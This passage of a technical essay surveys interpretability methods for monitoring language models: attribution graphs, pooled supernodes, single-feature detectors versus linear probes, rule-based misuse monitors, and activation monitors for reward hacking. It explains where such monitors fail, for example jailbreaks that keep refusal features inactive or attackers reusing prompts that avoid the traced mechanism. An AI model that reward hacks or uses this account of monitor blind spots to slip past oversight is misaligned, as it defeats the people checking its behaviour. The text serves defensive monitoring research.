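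They tested this on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which require Gemma 2 2B to identify an intermediate state or country. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. GPT-5 mini was given the question, which might have led it to label a group "Texas". But that probably doesn't fully explain the labels, because suppressing the intermediate supernodes in Gemma lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. These effects held for questions Gemma answered incorrectly as well as correctly, so a monitor couldn't use the presence of the step to determine whether an answer was correct.

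Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a supernode's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 93.4% of the time with the automatic supernodes and 66.6% with the human-made ones. In the other test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode, and it scored 83.2% with the automatic supernodes and 81.8% with the human-made ones. The automatic supernodes were much larger, with 26 features on average against five. When GPT-5 mini was given only the top 100 features, its supernodes had seven features on average and scored 83.1% on the first test and 82.1% on the second.

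Both tests measure how well a description fits its group, so a supernode could score well and still be the wrong unit for explaining the output. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about. The method also ignores where features are active and how they connect. *ADAG* (2026) uses some of that information when it groups neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote.

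Annotation by GPT-5 mini costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585, whereas a researcher needs an hour or two per graph. This let Patel and colleagues annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. Another language model chose ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. This is a good way to find hypotheses, but it would be expensive as a monitor. At ten million requests a day, annotating one small graph per request would cost $500,000 a day.

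### Testing labels on other prompts

A label based on one prompt can be wrong in a way that only other prompts reveal. In the Dallas graph, one feature peaked on the word "is", so it could have been a feature for that word. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, had a language model write a few short probe prompts about related concepts in similar sentences. On these, the feature also peaked on "the" and "as", and each peak came just before "capital", because the feature promotes that word.

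Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a specific word, detecting a family of related words, representing a relationship, or promoting an output word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. An analyst who disagrees with a grouping can look up which threshold produced it.

To check the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap the answer to one question for the answer to another. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question about one city, they suppressed that question's supernodes and amplified those from the graph of a question about a second city. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation included the start of the second question's answer. They tested four kinds of question, and also swapped random features from the same layers:

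| Question | Swaps tried | Success with supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each swap, the researchers used the best combination of supernodes and searched for a strength that worked. This raises the success rates, but they gave the random features the same advantage. They also made 49 swaps towards the Dallas question, the only question with a human-annotated graph. The automatic supernodes succeeded in 40, the human ones in 38, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, in 6.

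These results are better evidence of generality than matching labels, because features found on one prompt had the expected effect on another. But the prompts for each kind of question all follow one template, and the success rate varied widely between kinds. The tests also cover only short factual prompts on a small model. A method that works on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" may not work on a long conversation or a disguised request.

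### Combining the graphs

The simplest way to pool graphs is to count how often exactly the same feature appears. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) did this for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using graphs from 100 prompts per concept. The graphs varied in their peripheral features, but the features that best predicted a probe's score for the concept appeared more often than random features did. The difference was largest for toxicity and sentiment and smaller for reasoning. Part of this difference probably comes from how the predictive features were selected, since a feature that appears in only a few graphs is unlikely to predict well across all of them.

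Averaging edge strengths across graphs summarizes the connections but can mislead. Suppose one edge has a strength of 2 in one graph and is missing from nine others, while another has a strength of 0.2 in all ten. Both average 0.2, but only the second recurs. An edge that is positive on half the prompts and equally negative on the rest averages zero. A pooled graph therefore needs to show each edge's average strength and how many prompts support it. Ameisen and colleagues also use averages over many texts to filter the model's fixed virtual weights.

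Merging supernodes with similar meanings can align graphs that share no features, but any mistake in the labels carries over to the pooled graph.

Researchers can also subtract one graph from another to remove what they share. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested this with a system prompt of twelve paragraphs, each containing a different instruction, and eight user questions, each calling for one of those instructions. Compared with a neutral question, each user question increased the share of attribution that came from the paragraph with the relevant instruction. The comparison is needed because some paragraphs may receive a lot of attribution whatever the user asks.

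The comparison also needs a measure of ordinary variation. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma 2 2B's weights to change a single fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. They also measured how much features changed on prompts about related facts that the edit should have left alone. Over 500 edits, 96.2% of the features in the graph after the edit counted as more active than before, but only 14.0% increased by more than nearly all of those background changes. Without the background measurement, almost everything in the graph would have seemed to be about the edited fact.

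Their selection worked better for finding features that support the new answer than for finding those behind the old one. When they activated its top 5% of features in the unedited model, the new answer's score rose by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence. Choosing by influence worked as well or better for suppressing the old answer. The edit also made the transcoder less accurate, lowering the replacement score by about 0.3 on the edited fact, so some of the differences between graphs may come from the transcoder. Friedman and Song's software can pool results over rephrasings of the same fact, but they haven't evaluated the pooling.

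### Responses to suicidal ideation

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods to study why language models respond poorly to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The graphs are a small, exploratory part of the study. They cover 20 responses that a judging model had marked as inattentive to signs of risk or distress. Six came from Gemma 2 2B, seven from Llama 3.2 1B and seven from Qwen2.5 1.5B. No transcoders were available for that Qwen model, so the researchers traced its responses through Qwen3 1.7B instead.

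A response can have hundreds of tokens, and each needs its own graph. Goel and colleagues chose up to ten words per response by TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. This avoids making graphs for words like "the". But TF-IDF also favours words that make a response unusual, so stock phrases that several inattentive responses share are less likely to get a graph.

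Combining the graphs within one response is easy, because each graph covers the beginning of the same text. A feature at a given layer and position is therefore the same node in all of them. In each graph t, the researchers gave node v a rank $r_t(v)$ between 0 and 1, with lower values for more influential nodes and 1 for nodes that were missing. The node's importance over K graphs is

$$\iota(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t} r_t(v)$$

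With ten graphs, a node that ranks 0.4 in all of them has an importance of 0.6. A node that ranks 0.05 in one and is missing from the rest has a mean rank of 0.905 and an importance of 0.095. Features that matter throughout the response therefore tend to score higher than those that are decisive for a single word.

Positions no longer correspond between responses, so Goel and colleagues ignored them at this stage. They took the 100 most important features from each response. GPT-5 mini then wrote a list of concepts for each model and assigned every feature to a concept or to "other". The researchers then added up the edges between concepts.

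The graphs differed between the three models. In Gemma's, concepts for distress and danger appeared alongside hedging, such as "I'm not a professional", which appeared in five of the six responses. Llama's centred on the style of internet forums, with first-person stories and apologies. Qwen's contained concepts for suicide risk and for supportive language, but the two were only weakly linked. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can represent the risk and still write a generic reply, because other patterns determine the wording.

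That is plausible, but the graphs can't confirm it. All 20 responses were inattentive, and attentive ones might show the same concepts. GPT-5 mini also had instructions to favour concepts that recur across responses, so their recurrence is partly a result of the method. Counting exact feature matches avoids this problem. Gemma had 109 features that appeared in at least two responses, Llama had 91 and Qwen had 123. However, some features are active on almost any English text, and the study didn't include unrelated responses for comparison. Goel and colleagues call the graphs descriptive rather than causal. They propose comparing matched responses in which a model refused or engaged, then changing the candidate concepts to see what happens.

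### What exactly recurs?

"The explanation generalises" can mean that the same features recur, that the same mechanism recurs, or that no other mechanism produces the behaviour. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next.

Most of the pooling results are about features. The "during" test is evidence against individual features recurring across prompts, but the toxicity graphs and Goel and colleagues' exact matches show that some do. Supernodes recur more reliably, as in the 97 graphs with an intermediate step. Even when the same features are present on two prompts, they could contribute to the output in different ways.

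To show that a mechanism recurs, researchers have to compare connections or test their effects. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a different tracing method to study how models rate text, then reworded the instructions and traced the models again. In one of its comparisons, 74.9% of the edges found with either wording appeared with both. The overlap was 65% to 70% between two halves of the original data, and less than 5% between random sets of edges. Rewording the instructions therefore changed the mechanism no more than using different examples did. The swaps by Birardi and Paulo also support a shared mechanism, at least among prompts with the same template.

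*Query Circuits* (2025) found less overlap. It traced several phrasings of one question, keeping up to 500 edges for each, and compared them with a circuit averaged over 1,000 questions of the same type. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, which the paper treats as preliminary support for a common core. The differences among the remaining edges could come from noise in the tracing or from the model having several ways to reach the same answer.

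If a model can perform a task in several ways, finding one of them many times doesn't rule out the others. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* cites earlier evidence that circuits with different structures can perform the same task. Haiku's judgements about fruit colours involved different attention heads for matching and mismatching colours, so a researcher who traced only questions about yellow bananas would have found only one of the two sets. Suppressing a mechanism on one prompt can show that the behaviour depends on it for that prompt, but not for untested ones.

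How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A recurring feature can be a useful warning sign even if it catches only some attacks. But a claim that the monitor catches nearly all attacks needs evidence that harmful answers rarely arise without that feature, and none of these studies provides that evidence.

### How many graphs are enough?

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random and finds the same mechanism in every graph. The calculation that tells an operator how many harmless tasks an alarm threshold needs also gives a 95% upper bound p on the share of exceptions:

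$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 graphs without an exception, up to 3% of prompts could be exceptions, which would be 300,000 of ten million daily requests. A single exception among the 100 would raise the bound to about 4.7%. The bound is much higher for small samples. Eleven concepts appeared in all six of Gemma's responses in the suicidal-ideation study, but even if those responses had been a random sample, each concept could be missing from up to 39% of similar ones.

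As with false alarms, showing that exceptions occur in at most one in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 graphs without an exception. At an hour per graph, one person would need roughly 15 years of full-time work to annotate them. Automated annotation at five cents per graph would cost $1,500, which makes samples of this size realistic. The main difficulty is then the annotator's mistakes. GPT-5 mini missed the intermediate step in two of 100 graphs where people found it, and at that rate a researcher would have about 600 false exceptions to check. The opposite mistake is worse, because an annotator that reports the expected mechanism where it is absent hides a real exception.

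The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. A hundred questions about state capitals give no bound for requests about weapons. A random sample of real traffic doesn't help much either, because it may contain no attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing any. A company could sample from attacks it has already caught, but these may work differently from the ones it missed. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. If 3% of harmful prompts avoid the usual mechanism, an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, until most attacks avoid that mechanism.

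## Can a feature found in an attribution graph become a cheap detector?

A monitor can rely on a single feature if that feature is active on most harmful requests and inactive on nearly all others, even if the whole mechanism doesn't recur on every prompt. An engineer could trace a few cases once, find an important feature, and then compute only that feature.

For weapons requests, the engineer might start offline by making a graph for each of twenty requests. In the bomb example, the candidates include the features for making a bomb and those for requests about dangerous weapons. The engineer keeps the candidates that strongly influence the output in several graphs, suppresses them in the original model, and checks that the output changes as the graphs predict. The engineer then tests the features on harmless texts, such as histories of wartime bombing, because the graph of a harmful request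 doesn't show when else a feature is active. The features that pass both checks go into the software that serves users, and the graphs and the rest of the transcoder are no longer needed.

### One feature costs as much as one probe

Each feature in a transcoder, or in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has its own row $w_i$ of the encoder matrix and usually a constant $b_i$. Its activation is

$$a_i = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(w_i^{\top} x + b_i\right)$$

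If θ is the JumpReLU threshold, the feature is active exactly when

$$w_i^{\top} x > \theta - b_i$$

A linear probe on one token also compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Its weights come from training on labelled examples of harm, whereas a feature's weights come from training on unlabelled text.

No other feature appears in the calculation, so the monitor can skip all the others. Suppose the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token, which is common in models with about eight billion weights:

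| What the monitor computes at each token | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| One feature, or one linear probe | 4,096 |
| Twenty features | 81,920 |
| An SAE for one layer with 16,384 features | 67 million |
| A CLT with 30 million features | About 120 billion |

Computing one feature adds one multiplication for every two million the model already performs. Running the full cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would take about 15 times as many multiplications as running the model.

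Some dictionaries keep only the k highest features at each token, so whether one feature is active depends on all the others. The engineer can avoid this by comparing the feature's value with a fixed threshold. Choosing a threshold for the detector also makes sense with other dictionaries, because training sets their thresholds to reconstruct activations well, not to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Because of feature splitting, the engineer may also have to monitor several features, but checking even twenty takes very little compute.

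The equation also limits what a single feature can achieve. Training a linear probe searches all possible directions, including the feature's own, so with plenty of representative labelled data, the best linear probe on a layer is at least as good as any single feature that reads from that layer. A feature could still do better when labels are scarce or real requests differ from the training data, because the probe may learn accidental patterns. Several features with separate thresholds can also make distinctions that no single linear probe can.

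### Watching an edge

The detector keeps one node of the graph and drops its edges. An alarm therefore shows the operator that the weapons feature was active, which an unlabelled score would not, but it doesn't show why the feature was active or how it affected the rest of the model's computation.

A monitor could recover part of the explanation by tracking one edge of the attribution graph. In the earlier toy example, feature T received input from feature R on an earlier token, through one attention head. A detector for T alone reads 1.6 on one prompt and 3.16 on the other. If the monitor also computes R, stores its value and looks up how much attention the head gave to R's token, it can calculate that R supplied 0.6 of the 1.6 on the first prompt (38%) and 2.16 of the 3.16 on the second (68%). It needs no other features, because T's pre-activation gives the total.

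Checking an edge that runs straight along the residual stream takes little more than computing a second feature. Edges that pass through attention are harder to check because fast attention software usually doesn't store the attention weights, so the monitor would have to recalculate them for the head in question. With 128 numbers per head and 1,000 earlier tokens, that takes about 128,000 multiplications per token, which is still practical. But an edge that spans several layers has too many routes through attention heads to check them all.

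To watch a path, the monitor would repeat the calculation for each edge in it. The engineer has to choose the edges in advance, so the monitor would miss any other route to the same feature. If the known edges accounted for only a small share of the feature's activation, the operator would at least know that it had become active for a reason nobody had traced. Finding that reason requires a full graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) limits the work by tracing only selected tokens of a model's reasoning, but tracing each one still requires the transcoders and the backward passes.

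### Features against raw activations

If a single feature takes the same compute as a probe, the choice between them depends on which detects harm better. Most of the evidence is about SAE features rather than the transcoder features in attribution graphs, and most of it favours probes on raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They were compared with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations. The researchers then tested whether adding feature probes to the options would help an engineer who uses whichever method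 does best on validation data. The engineer would have chosen a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC on test data would have fallen slightly.

They also tried conditions that should favour features, cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the labels. Features brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with shifted test data, logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than a feature probe.

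One of those eight tasks shows how a well-chosen feature can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single feature did so with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Tracing only English prompts would not have revealed this problem.

When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest value over the whole text, the share of tasks on which features did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the raw-activation classifiers still used only the last token. When the researchers added an attention probe that uses the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. They suggest that a similarly weak comparison may explain an earlier result from Anthropic, which gave features a slight advantage on a single dataset.

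In a 2025 Google DeepMind report on a task much closer to monitoring, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. They then tested the probes on other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The test included harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

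This surprised the researchers, who had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than thousands of raw numbers. They found that the SAE was missing some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which used all its features, scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the shifted data than one trained on the original activations. Also, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and had similar doubts about transcoders.

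An SAE may also lack the feature that a monitor needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* created artificial activations from known features and trained four types of SAE on them. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new type of SAE that clearly beat older ones on another benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks.

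Most of these comparisons use AUROC, which can rank detectors differently from a test at a fixed false alarm rate. In one of Gao's experiments, a change that lowered the AUROC improved detection at the 10% false alarm limit. A feature inactive on almost all harmless text could therefore be more useful than its AUROC suggests. But a score of 0.999 leaves little room for a feature to do better on the jailbreak task.

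*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs can both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A readout along the first concept's direction gives 1 when that concept is alone, 0.5 when one of the others is also present, and 0 when all three are. A detector tuned on texts with one concept each could miss the first concept in a text that mixes all three. A single feature is also a linear readout, so finding it in a graph doesn't remove the problem.

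### When features help

Features are most useful when nobody has labelled examples of the harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained detectors on safe text only. Their simpler method computes the SAE features of many safe texts, sorts the texts into clusters, and scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster, using only the features that are active most often. On Llama 3 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for a standard measure of how unusual a data point is. On four of six models, one of their two methods was the best unsupervised detector. A linear probe trained on unsafe examples did better on all six models, scoring 0.972 on Llama 3 8B.

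A few labeled examples may be enough to train a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe on one to ten positive examples of spam and of dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which a company can easily collect, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Having a language model write variations of the positive examples helped about as much as doubling their number, but too many variations made the probes worse. These averages combine feature probes with other kinds, so they don't show which is better. Spam is also much easier to detect than a new form of misconduct.

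People can also use features to find mistakes in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones was for question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing the methods, so the raw-activation probe also benefited from what the features had revealed. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature whose output often didn't match the labels. A panel of three language models judged 25% of the labels to be wrong, and on those sentences the single feature was more accurate than the trained probes. A simpler method could probably have found the problem in both cases. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same errors by checking where a raw-activation probe's predictions differed from the labels.

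In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. This suggests using an attribution graph to find out what to look for, then training an ordinary probe to detect it.

A readable feature can still have a wrong explanation, though. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found that classifiers of malicious prompts can pick up accidental patterns in a dataset through SAE features, as they can through raw activations.

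### Rules over several signals

A single concept is often harmless until it appears together with another. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor that combines 23 signals by rule. They call the signals cognitive elements. Examples are making a threat, building trust, discussing taxes and telling someone to click on something. The rule for a tax scam is

$$\text{threat} \wedge \text{taxation}$$

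and the rule for phishing, which tricks people into giving away information, is

$$\text{creating content} \wedge (\text{click} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information})$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If two signals each give a false alarm on 5% of harmless conversations and are independent, requiring both reduces the rate to 0.25%. But if each detects 90% of harmful conversations, requiring both also reduces detection to 81%.

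Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise all 23 elements instead of using features from a dictionary. To get training data, they had GPT-4.1 write example texts for each element and recorded the outputs of a model's attention layers as that model revised the texts. They tested the monitor on nine kinds of misuse, with 100 harmful conversations and 500 related but harmless ones for each. On the open model Mistral 7B, the rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged between 0% and 2% of the harmless conversations in each category. A classifier trained directly on the kinds of misuse had an AUROC of 0.97 and flagged an average of 7% of the harmless conversations. The monitor added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that the model needed per token.

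The monitor did less well on ordinary conversations, falsely flagging 0.8% of one general dataset and 8.8% of another. At the higher rate, ten million harmless conversations would produce 880,000 false alarms. GPT-4.1 also wrote the test conversations, and the researchers set the thresholds using another 50 harmful conversations per category, so the results may be worse on attacks that people write.

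An alarm from a rule is easier to understand than one from a probe, since the operator can see which elements were present and on which tokens. The operator can also change a rule without retraining anything. But by default the rules check only whether the elements occurred somewhere in the conversation. If a user asked about taxes in one message and had the model write a villain's threat in another, the rule for tax scams would still apply. To distinguish this from a threat about taxes, the monitor would need some evidence that the two elements are connected, which an edge in an attribution graph provides. Features from graphs could also serve as elements, and Rozenfeld and colleagues name SAEs among the detectors worth trying.

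### Reward hacking as it happens

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used features to detect reward hacking, which Goodfire's probes also target. They fine-tuned three models with seven to eight billion weights, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking. Then they trained SAEs with 8,000 features on each model's last four layers, compressed the features into a smaller set of numbers, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two versions. The monitor averages the classifier's scores over all tokens and the four layers.

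They tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures not used to train the monitor, with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the monitor's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95, where 1 means finding every positive case without a false alarm. The signal in Llama was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end.

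Since the classifier learned to tell two versions of a model apart, it may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning rather than cheating in a particular answer. The F1 scores also apply to whole answers, so they don't show how reliable an alarm would be halfway through one. Wilhelm and colleagues report no classifier trained on raw activations, so it's unclear whether the SAEs helped at all. The SAEs do add computation: with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, computing 8,000 features at each of four layers takes about 131 million multiplications per token. The compression also mixes the features together, so the final score no longer depends on a few concepts that a person could check.

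### Causes and predictors

None of these detectors gets its features from attribution graphs. Doing so could help because a graph identifies features that the model uses, while a classifier may pick up any difference between two datasets. An attacker can leave out a question mark more easily than the concept of a bomb, if the model needs that concept to give useful instructions. Rozenfeld and colleagues make a similar argument for their elements, since a scammer who avoids threats may be less effective. They leave attacks of this kind to future work.

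However, a feature that helps cause an output can be a poor predictor of harm. The refusal in the bomb example depended partly on features for dialogue between a human and an assistant. Those features are active in practically every chat, so a detector that used them would flag nearly every chat. A useful detector needs a feature that differs between harmful and harmless requests, and finding one requires data from both.

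The detector's usefulness also depends on which output the engineer traces. If the engineer traces refusals, the most influential features may be the refusal features, and the detector would miss any jailbreak that works by keeping them inactive. The engineer would do better to trace harmful answers, or to pick earlier features that represent the request.

A feature can be a good predictor without causing the model's output. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. That pattern would disappear with a different dataset. Other predictors may stay reliable across datasets, even if they don't affect the output. For example, a feature for the style of a known hacking forum could be a useful warning sign even if the style has no effect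 on the model's answer.

The importance of causal features therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt as harmful whether or not the model complied, so there is no particular reason to expect the features that cause the model's answer to be the best predictors of that label. Reward hacking is something the model does, so the features that drive it are more promising predictors.

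The graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* showed that the two kinds of feature overlap, but this doesn't mean that choosing features from the graphs would have produced a better detector.

### How to test graph-guided selection

A fair experiment would compare tracing with a simple comparison of activations, using the same labelled cases and the same dictionary. One group of researchers would trace the harmful cases, choose the ten most influential features, and confirm them by intervention. Another would choose the ten features whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless cases. Both would then fit the same simple classifier to their features. Random features that are active equally often would show how much of the classifier's performance comes from the dictionary alone, and an attention probe on raw activations would show whether features are worth using. The researchers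 would also choose a set of features by suppressing each one in turn and measuring the effect on the output, to separate the value of tracing from the value of testing causes.

The test cases should include kinds of attack that none of the methods had in training, since knowing the causes is supposed to help with those. The researchers would set each method's threshold using harmless requests, then compare the shares of attacks caught. Establishing that a method raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests takes about 3,000 independent harmless cases. If one method catches 60% of attacks and the other 70%, reliably detecting the difference takes roughly 350 attacks per method when each is tested on a separate sample. Testing both on the same attacks would usually reduce that number.

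It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. selected features by how well they separated the classes. Friedman and Song compared features chosen by influence with features chosen another way, but measured how strongly the features changed a model's answer, not how well they detected anything.

The number of labelled cases should vary too, perhaps from three to several hundred. Graphs might help only when there are too few cases for supervised selection to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. If so, they would be most useful in the first days after a new kind of attack appears, before the company has collected enough examples to train an ordinary probe.

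## Can the model's weights be read directly to cover all inputs?

Scoring graphs, pooling them and turning their features into detectors all start from collected prompts. An attack unlike any of those prompts may depend on a connection that nobody has traced. If researchers could read the connections between features directly from the weights, which are the same for every request, they wouldn't need the right prompts in advance.

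### One number for each pair of features

Researchers call the fixed strength of the direct connection between two features a virtual weight. In a CLT, a source feature s writes to the outputs of several MLP layers before the layer at which the target feature t reads. Ameisen and colleagues add up the source's decoder vectors for those layers and take the inner product with the target's encoder vector:

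$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \right\rangle$$

An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers per token, the source's decoder vectors added up to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the target's encoder vector was (0.8, −0.4, 0.2). The virtual weight would be 0.48 − 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.5. A source with an activation of 2 would add 1 to the target's pre-activation at the same token, on any prompt.

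*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* derived this split in 2024 for transcoders that replace one layer each. The contribution of feature i to a later feature j on input x is

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \; \underbrace{\left(f_{dec}^{\,i} \cdot f_{enc}^{\,j}\right)}_{\text{the same for every input}}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, and the two vectors are its decoder and the later feature's encoder. SAEs don't allow this split across an MLP layer. They describe the activations before and after the layer, so an earlier feature reaches a later one through thousands of neurons, and the response of those neurons depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder replaces the neurons, which leaves only multiplication and addition between one feature's output and the next feature's input.

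The same calculation works for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's initial vector with a feature's encoder gives the token's direct effect on that feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the five highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers inferred from the weights alone that the feature probably responded to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

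To see how far this could go, the researchers picked nine features at random from a later layer and tried to work out what each one detected without seeing the texts on which it was active. One feature received its strongest inputs from features for semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973, and an opening bracket. They guessed that it detected semicolons in citations, and the hidden texts, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. Besides the weights, the researchers could see which earlier features were active on the hidden texts, and they needed this to decide which of the many connections to follow.

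### Connections that run through attention

The virtual weight covers only the route along the residual stream at a single token. When an attention head carries a source's output to a target on a later token, the contribution through that head is

$$A \cdot a_s \cdot \left\langle W_{OV}\, d_s,\; e_t \right\rangle$$

where A is the share of attention the head gives to the source's token, $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix for copying information, and $d_s$ and $e_t$ are the source's decoder and the target's encoder. The inner product is again the same for every input, so a researcher can calculate one virtual weight per head. But A can be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the prompt, and as the earlier toy example showed, a change in attention can make a different feature the main cause.

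Reading the weights directly works best when researchers already know which attention head matters. For the task about the dates of a war, which Goodfire also used, earlier studies had identified one head in GPT-2 Small as important. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* looked up the strongest fixed connections through that head into the relevant late features, and some of them came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

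Without such knowledge, there are too many routes to check. If two features are ten layers apart and each layer has 32 heads, information has 33 options at each layer (pass through one of the heads or skip them all), so there are 33¹⁰ routes, or about 1.5 quadrillion. But a monitor can't ignore attention, because the simplest virtual weights leave out steps such as combining "make" with "bomb".

### Connections that the model never uses

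Even along the residual stream, many virtual weights are misleading. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a "Say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. Some made sense, such as those with a feature for ultimate frisbee and another feature for saying the name of a game. Many others had no clear relation to games.

The explanation is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 1/64, positive or negative. Among 30 million random source vectors, about nine would by chance have an inner product above 5/64 with a given target vector. If two features are never active on the same text, training does little to remove the connection between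 them, so a large virtual weight can exist without ever affecting an output.

To test how common this is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections joined features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. For many ranges of small weights, fewer than 10% of the connections did. Even among the largest positive weights, those in the top one in a million, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. The researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since the sample may have missed the texts on which these connections are used.

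### Cleaning the weights with data

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active its features are in real text. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\; a_i\right] V_{ij}$$

Here i is the source, j is the target, and 𝔼 is the average over all tokens in a dataset. The term $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so the source's activation counts only on those tokens. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's usual meaning. The target-weighted version (TWERA) therefore gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

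$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_j\, a_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_j\right]}\, V_{ij}$$

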